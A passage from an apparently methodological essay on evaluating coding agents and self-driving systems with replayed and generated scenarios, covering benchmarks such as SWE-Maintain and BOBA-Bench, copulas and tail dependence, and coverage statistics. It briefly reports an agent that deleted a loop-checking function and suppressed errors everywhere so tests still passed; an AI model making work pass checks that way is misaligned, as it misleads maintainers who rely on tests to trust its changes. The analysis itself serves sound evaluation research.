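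The experiment covered five coding systems with two models each and produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved an average of 45.6% of the later tasks when they started from the developers' code and 40.0% when they started from their own. Starting from human code therefore raised their success rate by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), or about a seventh. Agents did better from the developers' code in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap is unlikely to be noise, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

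This 5.6-point gap is far smaller than the one in SWE-Milestone, but the two tests measure different things. SWE-Maintain's sequences are short, and the typical change is only 17 lines long. The gap grew from 4.0 points after one inherited change to 7.2 after two, so longer sequences might produce a larger gap. The 5.6 points also cover only the new task, and the gap is 14.0 points if all the earlier tests must pass as well.

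One case shows how an agent's mistake can carry over into later work. An agent had to add a function that reads a description of code changes from text. The developers had treated the text like an open file, but the agent split it into lines and lost the newline characters, so it failed the hidden tests without knowing it. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text too. The agent found its own earlier code, copied the method and failed again. When it started the same task from the developers' code instead, it used their method and passed.

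Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs according to whether the agent's inherited code passed all the earlier tests.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | New and earlier tests all pass, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code | Difference in solving the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
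| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The agent solved the new task less often when the inherited code was already failing tests, and it almost never repaired that code. When the inherited code passed, the agent did about as well as it did starting from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the unrepaired failures cause the lower success rate and that agents' code is not otherwise harder to maintain.

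The first half of this conclusion seems right, although "failures" covers more than faulty code. In 28% of cases where the inherited code was failing, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the feature was missing. The second half is less certain, because code that passes its tests is probably better in other ways too, and a bad design has little chance to cause problems over one or two small changes.

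Deng and colleagues give an example of code that might cause trouble later. An agent had to make the command shell nushell report an error when somebody uses "break" outside a loop. It deleted the function that checks for loops and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". A developer who later needed the deleted function would have to write it again, but a sequence of three tasks will rarely be long enough to include that work.

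### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) used much longer sequences. Its test, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from 140 Python projects. The agent starts a new conversation for each request, continues from the code it left behind, and isn't told whether its earlier work passed. A chain is complete if, after the last request, the code passes every hidden test that still applies.

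Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models newer than those in SWE-Milestone. The models completed 51% of the chains on average, with 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 53.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the 95% of requests that agents complete when given them one at a time.

That contrast is misleading, because one figure counts requests and the other counts whole chains. If an agent had a 95% chance of succeeding on each request and its mistakes never affected later ones, it would get through 20 requests without a failure 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. The actual figure was about 39%. The 51% is higher because it also includes chains in which the agent failed along the way but repaired the damage by the end. So the fall from 95% to 51% is not in itself evidence that mistakes affect later requests.

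Better evidence comes from what happens after a mistake. These are averages over the ten models:

| Earlier requests still failing | Success on the next request |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| One | 88.3% |
| Two | 82.4% |
| Three or more | 73.6% |

Some of this decline occurs because difficult requests tend to cluster. Cuadron and Gupta therefore took the requests that followed a mistake and had agents attempt them starting from the developers' code as well. The failure rate was 9 to 19 points lower with the developers' code. When they compared human code with agent code that had passed every test, the difference was only about one point on average, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' result for inherited code that passes.

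New damage was more common than in the shorter features that Wang and colleagues tested. In 23% to 43% of chains, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had been passing. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 requests, it is about 1% to 3% per request, which looks negligible in a short test but adds up over a long one.

### What outside feedback recovers

Cuadron and Gupta also tried giving the agent one chance to repair its work after each failed request, with a message saying only that verification had failed. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

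More detailed feedback works better. With two of the models, one message naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Starting a new conversation without any message didn't help, so the benefit came from the information, not from a second look at the code.

Agents seem unable to produce this information themselves. Wang and colleagues found that in the stages after a failed one, agents overlooked the earlier mistake 94.9% of the time. They noticed it 50 times and repaired it in 34 of those cases. Using a second agent as a reviewer doesn't help much either. In BOBA-Bench, seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of wrong solutions, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones.

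The eight-point gain depends on somebody noticing every failure, because the messages were based on the hidden tests. A person trying out the program would overlook some faults and might report others that don't exist. Cuadron and Gupta tested false reports and found that rejecting one correct solution in ten lowered the score by at most 2 points. They did not test overlooked faults, which are probably more common and would reduce the gain.

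### Would the maintainers have asked for the same things?

In all four tests, the requests come from the project's human history, regardless of what the agent has done to the code. The maintainers don't react to the agent's changes, just as cars in replayed traffic don't react to the test car.

Tests that replay a fixed series of requests differ from real use most clearly in that they contain no messages responding to the agent's work. A maintainer who asks for a feature and gets a broken one will usually say so before asking for the next. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, examined 8,728 sessions in which the company's programmers used a coding assistant. The user sent another message in 43.5% of them. The first such message added a constraint in 30.1% of cases, clarified a requirement in 19.7%, and asked for more functionality in only 17.9%. Replaying fixed requests is a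 reasonable way to test an agent that works unattended, but it will underestimate how well an agent performs with an attentive user.

Fixed requests can also produce the equivalent of a false collision. In SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called "xrange". The developers defined the name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task needed it. Both solutions passed. But code that the developers added later used "xrange" again, and the name was undefined in the agent's version, so 8 of the 10 tests for a later, unrelated task failed.

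Pan and colleagues blame the agent for fixing only the symptoms. That is partly fair, but the developers wrote the new code for a file that the agent's version has replaced, just as the driver braked for a car that is no longer there. Somebody adding that code to the agent's version would have got an error the first time they ran it and would have written it differently.

Replay can also hide an agent's faults. A project's log contains bug reports about its own developers' mistakes. If an agent makes a different mistake, the log contains no request to fix it, and the mistake counts against the agent only if a hidden test covers it. The reconstructed crashes in Chandler had the same limitation, because they included none that only Waymo's software would have caused.

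Requests may also fit the developers' design better than the agent's. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or functions that expected different inputs, so some of that code may have worked with its own names and inputs. Agents were still 4.4 points worse at the new task when Pan and colleagues counted only cases in which the inherited code ran but gave wrong results. When the earlier tests passed, agents also did as well starting from their own code as from the developers', whereas they should have done worse if the requests suited only the developers' design. However, agent code that passes tests written for the developers' code probably resembles it, so this result is weak evidence about designs that are very different and equally good.

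Even the order of the requests is not always the original one.

| Test | Sequences | Tasks in each | Order | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 7 | 9 to 23 | Rebuilt from dependencies | Code and session |
| SWE-Maintain | 100 | 3 | Original, usually with gaps | Code |
| BOBA-Bench | 280 | 20 | Original, consecutive | Code |
| FeatureArc | 73 | 2 to 10 | Stages of one feature, other changes left out | Code and session |

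SWE-Maintain leaves gaps of up to 316 commits between tasks. FeatureArc's problem is its starting state, which Wang and colleagues made by removing the feature from the finished project. The agent therefore builds the first stage in a program whose other code dates from after the last stage. They removed documents that gave away later stages, but the surrounding code may still contain hints about them. BOBA-Bench follows the log most closely, although language models wrote its instructions, as they did for SWE-Milestone and FeatureArc.

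Every agent gets the same requests, so these departures matter less for comparing agents than for predicting how a project would go. For prediction, a tester could have a language model play the maintainer and respond to the agent's code, but the results would then depend on how realistic that maintainer is, as with simulated drivers. A tester could also favour requests whose cause lies outside the project. In one SWE-Milestone milestone, for example, the agent has to switch to a new version of a database library. The library's developers would have released that version whatever the agent had written, so the request would probably have come anyway.

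## Generating new scenarios from recorded ones

Replay is limited to situations that somebody recorded. A tester who needs more can fit a statistical model to the record and draw new scenarios from it. These can be realistic where the record has plenty of examples. Rare combinations of events are harder to generate realistically, because the record contains few of them and the results depend more on the model's assumptions.

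### Reducing a manoeuvre to a few numbers

In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) say that covering the variety of real traffic by replaying recordings would take an unrealistic amount of data. They worked with two manoeuvres, a vehicle ahead slowing down and a vehicle cutting in from another lane. Their data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 people, who each drove a test car along a set route, mostly on motorways. The recordings contain 1,150 slowdowns and 289 cut-ins.

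Fifty-three numbers describe each slowdown. Fifty are the leading vehicle's acceleration at evenly spaced moments, and the other three are its initial speed, the duration of the slowdown, and the initial time gap between the two vehicles. A thousand examples are far too few to estimate how 53 quantities vary together, but many of the numbers are redundant because a vehicle's acceleration changes little from one moment to the next.

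*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) takes advantage of this. It finds patterns in which the numbers tend to rise and fall together, and ranks the patterns by how much of the variation between scenarios they explain. Each scenario is then approximately

average + c₁ × pattern 1 + c₂ × pattern 2 + …

For slowdowns, the first four patterns explain 90.4% of the variation, so four numbers (c₁ to c₄) can stand in for the original 53. (De Gelder and colleagues first scaled the data so that the 50 accelerations together counted as much as each of the other three numbers.)

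Take the recorded slowdown that required the hardest braking from the car behind. Its four numbers are 2.21, 0.30, −0.03 and 2.16. The average time gap is 1.49 seconds, and one unit of each pattern changes it by 0.28, −0.06, 0.29 and −0.08 seconds. The reconstructed gap is

1.49 + 2.21 × 0.28 + 0.30 × (−0.06) + (−0.03) × 0.29 + 2.16 × (−0.08) = 1.91 seconds

which is also the recorded value. The acceleration curve comes back less exactly, because four patterns give only a smoothed version of it. If a driver brakes, eases off and brakes again, the reconstruction may show one steady slowdown.

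### Drawing new manoeuvres and checking them

The next step is to estimate how probable each combination of the four numbers is. De Gelder and colleagues used *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve (the kernel) on every recorded scenario and averages the curves. Drawing from the result is simple:

1. Pick one of the recorded scenarios at random.
2. Add a little random noise to each of its four numbers.
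3. Convert the four numbers back into a full manoeuvre.

The width of the bell curves determines how much noise is added. To choose it, the researchers left out one recorded scenario at a time, estimated the density from the others, and looked for the width that made the omitted scenarios most probable. Nicol and colleagues' bootstrap for news clicks also reuses recorded events with added noise.

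The generated scenarios should resemble real ones without merely copying them. De Gelder and colleagues measured the resemblance with the *Wasserstein distance*. If each set of scenarios were a pile of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

This distance detects wrong combinations of values, which comparing one quantity at a time would miss. Suppose half of the real scenarios have a low speed and a short gap, written (0, 0), and the other half have a high speed and a long gap, (1, 1). A faulty generator produces (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. The distributions of speed and gap each match the real ones, but every generated scenario has to move by 1 to become a real one, so the distance is 1.

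A generator that only copied its training data would also get a low distance. De Gelder and colleagues therefore kept 20% of the recordings for testing and added a penalty:

score = D(test, generated) + 0.25 × [D(test, generated) − D(training, generated)]

where D is the Wasserstein distance and a lower score is better. The penalty grows when the generated scenarios are closer to the training data than to the test data. For slowdowns, copies of the training data scored 0.97 and the kernel method scored 0.84. These are medians over 200 random splits, with 10,000 generated scenarios each time.

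They also compared the method with simpler ones. In the fixed descriptions in the last row, for example, a vehicle's speed follows part of a sine curve as it slows down.

| Description of the manoeuvre | Estimated density | Slowdowns | Cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Kernels, numbers may depend on one another | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SVD | Kernels, numbers assumed independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| SVD | Gaussian (a single bell curve) | 1.00 | 1.33 |
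| Fixed in advance | Best of four methods | 2.31 | 1.67 |

Both descriptions use four numbers for a slowdown, so the large gain over the fixed description comes from using the data to choose which numbers to use. For cut-ins, assuming independence gave a slightly better score. This may be because, with only 231 cut-ins, the errors in estimating the dependence outweighed the benefit of including it.

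The evidence for the score is partly circular. To check that the score tracks the true distance, de Gelder and colleagues needed to know the true distribution, so they used scenarios from their own generator as the "real" ones. The score's correlation with the true distance was about 0.99 on these scenarios, which may suit their method better than real traffic does.

Most of the generated scenarios will be easy for a self-driving car. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using *importance sampling* to concentrate on the dangerous ones. A tester could draw hard braking 50 times as often as the fitted density does, and count each result as one fiftieth of a case. But they warn that if the record contains no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, the generator is unlikely to produce any, even with importance sampling.

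The other vehicle also follows a path that the generator has fixed in advance, so manoeuvres such as merging would still need reactive traffic.

### Correlations that disappear in the extremes

SVD makes the four numbers uncorrelated across the training data, yet in the slowdown results, treating them as independent raised the score from 0.84 to 0.99. The numbers must therefore depend on one another in a way that ordinary correlation doesn't measure. For safety tests, the most important dependence of this kind is between extreme values.

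A *copula* separates the dependence between two quantities from their individual distributions. Replace each value by its rank, so that a delay longer than 99% of all delays becomes 0.99. The copula C is the joint distribution of these ranks:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) is the same for Y. Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution can be written this way, with only one possible copula if the individual distributions are continuous. A tester can therefore take the individual distributions from data and combine them with any copula at all, including one that is wrong about extremes.

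The *tail-dependence coefficient* measures how often extremes coincide:

λ = limit of P(X's rank is above u, given that Y's rank is above u), as u approaches 1

If λ is 0.25, X is extreme in about a quarter of the cases where Y is equally extreme, however far out we set the threshold.

The usual default is the *Gaussian copula*, the dependence between two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ. Its coefficient is zero for every correlation below one. To see why, write

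X = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is an independent, normally distributed shock. When Y passes a high threshold t, it usually does so by very little. For X to reach t as well, Z has to be at least about t × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). This requirement increases with t without limit, so the probability of meeting it falls to zero.

As two events become rarer, the probability that one accompanies the other can decline slowly. *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (Andersen, Laub and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2016) lists a measure of the speed of this decline for many copulas. For the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, the measure implies that the probability falls to roughly a tenth when both events become 1,000 times rarer.

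A *Student t copula* behaves differently. We can construct it by taking two correlated normal quantities and dividing both by the same random number. When that number is small, both quantities become extreme together, much as a storm can break a traffic light and flood a lane. How much the number varies depends on a setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, with more variation for a low ν. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, give the coefficient as

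λ = 2 × P(T > √(ν + 1) × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T follows a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the threshold is √5 × √(1/3) = 1.29. T exceeds it with probability 0.127, so λ is 0.25.

The table gives the probability that the second condition occurs when the first one does, for two equally rare conditions.

| Frequency of each condition | Independent | Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | Student t, correlation 0.5, ν = 4 |
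|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.3% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 25% |

If two conditions each occur in 1 in 1,000 scenarios, we would expect a million scenarios to include about 54 with both conditions under the Gaussian copula and 262 under the Student t copula. In the earlier example of the broken traffic light, the frequencies matched but the pair was missing. Here the correlations match too, but the Gaussian copula still produces only about a fifth as many pairs. A correlation coefficient of zero also doesn't imply independence. If the conditions were independent, we would expect only one pair.

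### The stock market's worst days

Long daily records of stock prices show what real extremes can look like. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, compared 20 large American stocks with the S&P 500 index from July 1962 to December 2000. Each stock made up less than 1% of the index, so it could not have moved the index much by itself.

For every stock, two to five of its ten worst days between 1980 and 2000 were also among the index's ten worst. If the stocks had been independent of the index, the expected number would have been about 0.02.

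Correlation explains only part of this. United Technologies and Walgreen had correlations of about 0.54 and 0.47 with the index. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 predicts about 0.7 shared days out of ten, but United Technologies had four and Walgreen had three. On 19 October 1987, 12 of the 20 stocks had their worst loss of the period.

Adding a common cause to a generator may not be enough to make extreme failures happen together. Malevergne and Sornette model a stock's return as a multiple of the market's return plus independent noise. If the market's return is normally distributed, the tail-dependence coefficient is zero, whatever the distribution of the noise. The coefficient can be positive only if the market has extreme movements much more often than a normal distribution would produce. Similarly, if a generator includes a storm that affects both the traffic lights and the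 road, but the storm's strength is normally distributed, the worst failures will still occur almost independently.

### Few events determine the tail

Even a long record contains few extremes, so a tester has little data for measuring tail dependence and choosing a copula that matches it.

Malevergne and Sornette tested the Gaussian copula on pairs drawn from 22 stocks, six currencies and six metals. They could reject it for the metals, but not for most of the stocks and currencies. They also couldn't reject a Student t copula with enough degrees of freedom. They calculate that for highly correlated pairs, a Gaussian copula could pass these tests while missing a tail dependence of up to 0.6, or three out of five joint extremes.

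The 20 stocks show how uncertain an estimate can be. Malevergne and Sornette assumed that large losses follow a power law, which let them estimate each stock's coefficient from more data than the ten worst days. The totals below cover all 20 stocks, with ten worst days for each.

| Period | Shared worst days implied by the estimates | Actual shared worst days |
|---|---|---|
| July 1962 to December 1979 | 45 of 200 | 23 of 200 |
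| January 1980 to December 2000 | 40 of 200 | 68 of 200 |

The estimates were too high by a factor of about two in the first period and too low by a factor of 1.7 in the second. Malevergne and Sornette attribute the first error to a calm market that produced few large losses, and much of the second to the 1987 crash. Excluding the 12 stocks' worst losses on the day of the crash reduces the count from 68 to 56. A tester fitting a generator in 1979 would have had no such day in the data, while one fitting it in 2000 would have had to decide whether the crash was typical of extreme days or an exception.

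Kernel density estimation doesn't require choosing a copula, but it adds no information about how often extremes occur together. Each generated scenario is a small variation on a complete recorded one, so if two extremes occurred together in one of 920 recordings, they will occur together in about one in 920 generated scenarios. For the same reason, the generated scenarios can be only slightly more extreme than the recorded ones.

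De Gelder and colleagues' score would barely reflect the difference. Suppose the generator misses a kind of manoeuvre that occurs in one of every 1,000 real scenarios and is ten standard deviations from anything it produces. Missing it adds only about 0.01 to the Wasserstein distance, and a test set of 230 slowdowns has a 79% chance of not containing it. A good score is therefore evidence about ordinary driving. For joint extremes, it would be more informative to run the test with two or three plausible copulas and report how much the failure rate changes.

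### Offices built from published statistics

An office assistant's surroundings consist of messages, documents and people, which are harder to describe with a few numbers. Designers of office tests therefore take some features from data and have a language model write the rest.

*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 12 invented workplaces. A typical workplace has 200 to 400 messages spread over five to seven channels, along with documents such as monitoring logs and audit reports. In one example, someone claims in a direct message that an outage lasted four minutes, but the monitoring log shows 47. New messages and files arrive in 45 of the 337 rounds of questions and tasks, and some overturn answers that were correct earlier.

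Ji and colleagues constrained the workplaces with more than 200 published distributions of quantities such as email volume, messaging activity and software changes. Messages follow a daily rhythm suited to the scenario, and 30% to 50% of them are irrelevant. Close contacts appear about 100 times as often as distant ones.

The storyline of each scenario starts from a hidden account of what really happened, with a timeline and a list of the contradictions the agent will meet. Ji and colleagues wrote the first scenarios by hand and derived rules from them for generating the others. For example, every scenario must contain exactly one point on which the sources agree and at least one update that reverses an earlier answer.

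The data thus determine how often and at what hours people write, while the designers and their rules determine how messages relate to events. In a real outage, the engineers might all stop emailing just as the monitoring log fills up and a manager starts asking for news. Separate distributions of message volume and timing can't capture that connection. The published sources also describe different groups of people, including email users, open-source programmers and mobile phone customers, so they can't show how email and code changes vary together in one office.

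GPT-5.5 did best among the models tested, with 78% of rounds correct. Ji and colleagues found that the number of updates mattered less than their design. Agents coped with updates that only added to earlier evidence, but often failed when they had to reinterpret it. The published distributions don't determine how often real offices require such reinterpretation, so the 78% is useful for comparing models on the same workplaces but doesn't estimate how often an assistant would be right in a real one.

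Ji and colleagues checked their scenarios thoroughly and found 37 errors before testing any agents. However, they compared each scenario with its own specification, so the checks could show that a workplace was consistent but not that it resembled a real one.

### Dated timelines from real research

Sahu and Arora (2026), in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, describe a system from Microsoft that starts from real documents instead of statistics. It reads material that a product team already has, such as interview notes, support tickets and reports of incidents, and looks for situations that recur across them. It then expands a situation in four steps, with a person approving the results along the way:

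1. Create the people involved and decide what each of them may see.
2. Write a story that establishes what causes what.
3. Turn the story into a timeline with exact times.
4. Write the emails, chats, tickets and code changes that the events would have produced.

The order matters because, when Sahu and Arora went straight from people to a timeline, they got a collection of unrelated events.

In one example, a payment service begins to fail. The alert arrives at 18:42, and the engineer on call acknowledges it at 18:47. At 19:05 he notes that a recent configuration change may be responsible. Someone proposes a fix at 20:10, and the incident ends at 20:55.

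Suppose the engineer asks an assistant at 19:05 for the status of the incident. The correct answer is that he has acknowledged it, but no cause or fix is known yet. A test that uses only the final state of the records would mark this answer wrong and accept "resolved". It would also show the agent incident entries written after 19:05.

The system therefore rebuilds each record as it stood at the chosen moment. Simple rules delete later entries and blank out any field that depends on them, such as the time of resolution. A language model handles what the rules can't, for example by rewriting a description that mentions the eventual fix. The system does this before the test and stores the results, so every agent gets the same records. Sahu and Arora acknowledge that they still need a way to check whether the rebuilt records are accurate.

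Here the generator takes the kind of situation from the data and makes up almost everything that happens in it. That includes the five minutes before the engineer responded, the hour before anybody proposed a fix, and the link between the configuration change and the failure. These details may be plausible, but the system has no fitted distribution to make long delays as common as in real incidents, or to make a slow response more likely when another service is also down.

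Searching for recurring situations also tends to exclude rare combinations. If two systems failed together once and only one report mentions it, the case will probably not become a scenario. Support tickets and complaints, however, overrepresent problems, so the scenarios may include fewer rare combinations and more failures than ordinary work does.

A company with several hundred real incident records could test the generated timelines the way de Gelder and colleagues tested manoeuvres. It could describe each incident by a few numbers, such as the delay before somebody responded, the time until a fix and the number of services affected. It could then set aside some real incidents and measure how far the generated incidents are from them. This would show whether typical delays and their correlations are realistic. It would not check the text of the messages, and the company would still have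 very few incidents in which several services failed at once.

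## Coverage: what a finite record can show about rare events

A generator fitted to a record has the same gaps as the record, so a tester needs to know how large they are. The tester should check both whether the record contains every kind of situation that matters and how precisely it determines the failure rate. A record can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. Ten million miles on a single motorway would give a precise crash rate for that motorway but might not include any junctions. A collection with one example of every manoeuvre would include all the manoeuvres but couldn't show how often each leads to a crash.

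### Sorting recorded scenarios into kinds

A United Nations working party is developing a scenario-based method for approving automated vehicles. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how a manufacturer could apply it. The manufacturer would search databases such as StreetWise, SafetyPool and ADScene for scenarios that belong to the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. It would turn these into tests in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads, and then show the authorities how much of the domain the tests cover. Each database usually comes from one region or country, so a European project has built a common interface for searching several at once.

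No database can hold every variation of every scenario, so developers measure coverage by category. Experts can define the categories in advance. SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving, lists about 95 kinds of conflict in 13 groups, such as rear-end conflicts and turns across another vehicle's path. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) had people label ten-second clips with these categories and then trained models to label the rest.

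Software can also form the groups itself. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent a traffic scene as a graph of road users linked by relations such as "follows" or "drives alongside". They match these graphs against hand-drawn patterns, and also train a neural network to place similar scenes close together, which reveals clusters and unusual scenes without predefined patterns. They note that most coverage measures treat factors one at a time, or at most two or three together. A single-factor measure would count both the broken traffic light and the flooded lane as covered, even if no scenario contained both.

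*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of gap in a database. The scenarios may leave out something in the driving data, or the driving data may leave out something in the operational design domain. A developer can find the first kind by going back to the recordings, but the second is harder to find because it involves roads and days that nobody recorded.

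### How many scenarios before a rare kind appears

Suppose a kind of scenario makes up a share p of all driving, and each recorded scenario is an independent draw from an urn that contains all driving. The probability that n draws miss this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one example, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

We need about 3,000 recordings for a 95% chance of capturing at least one event of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, and about 300,000 for a kind that occurs once in 100,000. For a 99% chance, those numbers rise to about 4,600 and 460,000.

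A complete database needs every kind of rare event, and the more kinds there are, the more likely it is to miss at least one. This is known as the *coupon collector's problem*. If ten kinds each occur once in 1,000 scenarios, it takes about 5,300 recorded scenarios to have a 95% chance of getting all ten.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use simulation to decide when to stop recording. They take the frequencies of the known scenario types, add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a frequency of their choice, and simulate drawing scenarios until every type has appeared. They stop recording if the real record has more scenarios than the simulation required and contains no new type. One of their invented examples has a record of 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. Finding all 45 and a further type with a frequency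 of 1 in 10,000 would take 46,561 scenarios at 99% confidence, so they consider the record complete down to that frequency. For a frequency of 1 in 100,000, they would need about 513,000 scenarios.

A record can pass this check and still miss many kinds of scenario. Suppose another 1,000 kinds of scenario exist, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, together making up 1% of all scenarios. A record of 50,000 scenarios misses each kind with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. About 600 kinds will be missing, and the vehicle will meet one of them in 0.6% of future scenarios. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the share of future scenarios whose kind is missing from the record, by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the record by the number of scenarios in it. In this example about 300 kinds would appear once, so the estimate is 300/50,000, or 0.6%.

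The calculation also requires independent samples of the driving that the vehicle will actually do. Hauer and colleagues warn that someone who records only in flat country is unlikely to encounter scenarios typical of mountains, however long they record.

### Completeness depends on the categories

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the urn calculation to categories found by a neural network. The scenarios come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario records the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours over three seconds. The network learns a fixed number of typical scenarios and assigns each recorded scenario to the most similar one. Roßberg and colleagues trained the network three times on the same 9,841 scenarios, with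 a different number of categories each time, and calculated how many scenarios a record would need to be complete at 95% confidence.

| Categories in use | Needed if the unseen kind has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 | Needed if it has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

For the higher frequency, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. The number required probably jumps because the finer division produced a category with only one recorded scenario. A category seen once in 9,841 scenarios has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 10,000, so by the 3/p rule it takes about 29,500 scenarios to be 95% sure of seeing it.

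This result seems compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of categories made no difference, although Roßberg and colleagues think the two contradict each other. Hauer and colleagues also found that the rarest categories determine how many scenarios are needed, and a finer division usually creates rarer categories. One of their examples, with 15 very rare categories, needed 46,000 scenarios, while the others needed 3,000.

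More troublingly, a developer can make a record look complete by choosing coarse categories. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that too few categories would group dissimilar scenarios together, and that no reliable measure exists for choosing the right number. Their figures are also approximate because they had to limit the number of simulated draws. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, which means the category frequencies are not those of real traffic.

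They object to categories that experts define in advance, because such categories can't reveal a kind of scenario nobody thought of. For example, one of Hauer and colleagues' distributions comes from a study whose researchers defined six types of city driving by hand and assigned all their data to those six, so a seventh could never appear. Clustering solves only part of the problem, because the network also assigns every new scenario to one of its existing categories, however poor the match. The tester would have to check separately for scenarios that fit none of them well. And since the network receives only positions and speeds, it could detect a mattress on the road only if the traffic swerved around it.

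Even when the record contains a kind of scenario, the test may not exercise it. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others. One version of the software cuts in too close, so the recording exposes a fault. The next version keeps a larger distance and doesn't change lanes, so the same recording no longer tests lane changes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) conclude that testers need to derive new cases for each new system.

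Practitioners don't seem to have solved these problems. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated vehicles, said they continuously add road data and generated scenarios to their collections, but none reported an established method for deciding when a collection covers enough.

### What a test without failures shows

The urn equation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test produces no failures. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*.

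One million conversations without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per million. Now take a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The probability that a sample of one million contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a chatbot fails once in every 10 million conversations, a test of about one million conversations, similar in size to the sample behind Deployment Simulation, would miss the failure about nine times out of ten. With 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot would fail ten times a day. The tester would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

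The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving systems, uses the same reasoning, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains. If A is the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous event per mile and α is the accepted risk of passing a bad system, the system must drive −ln(α)/A miles without such an event. With α = 0.05, this is about 3/A miles.

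If an event occurs, the system has failed the test, and the developer can't make up for it by driving further. A test planned from the start to allow one event requires a distance of 4.74/A. If the developer instead plans to drive 3/A and decides to continue to 4.74/A only after one event has occurred, a system exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. The same applies to a chatbot developer who enlarges the sample after an unwelcome result.

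### How many miles would demonstrate safety

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, uses this kind of calculation to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet with no fatal crashes would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

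A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs more miles. To estimate its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, it has to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count of x events is roughly 1.96/√x. At the death rate of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

The third calculation is for a fleet whose true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. The distance needed to show that it is better is

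n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

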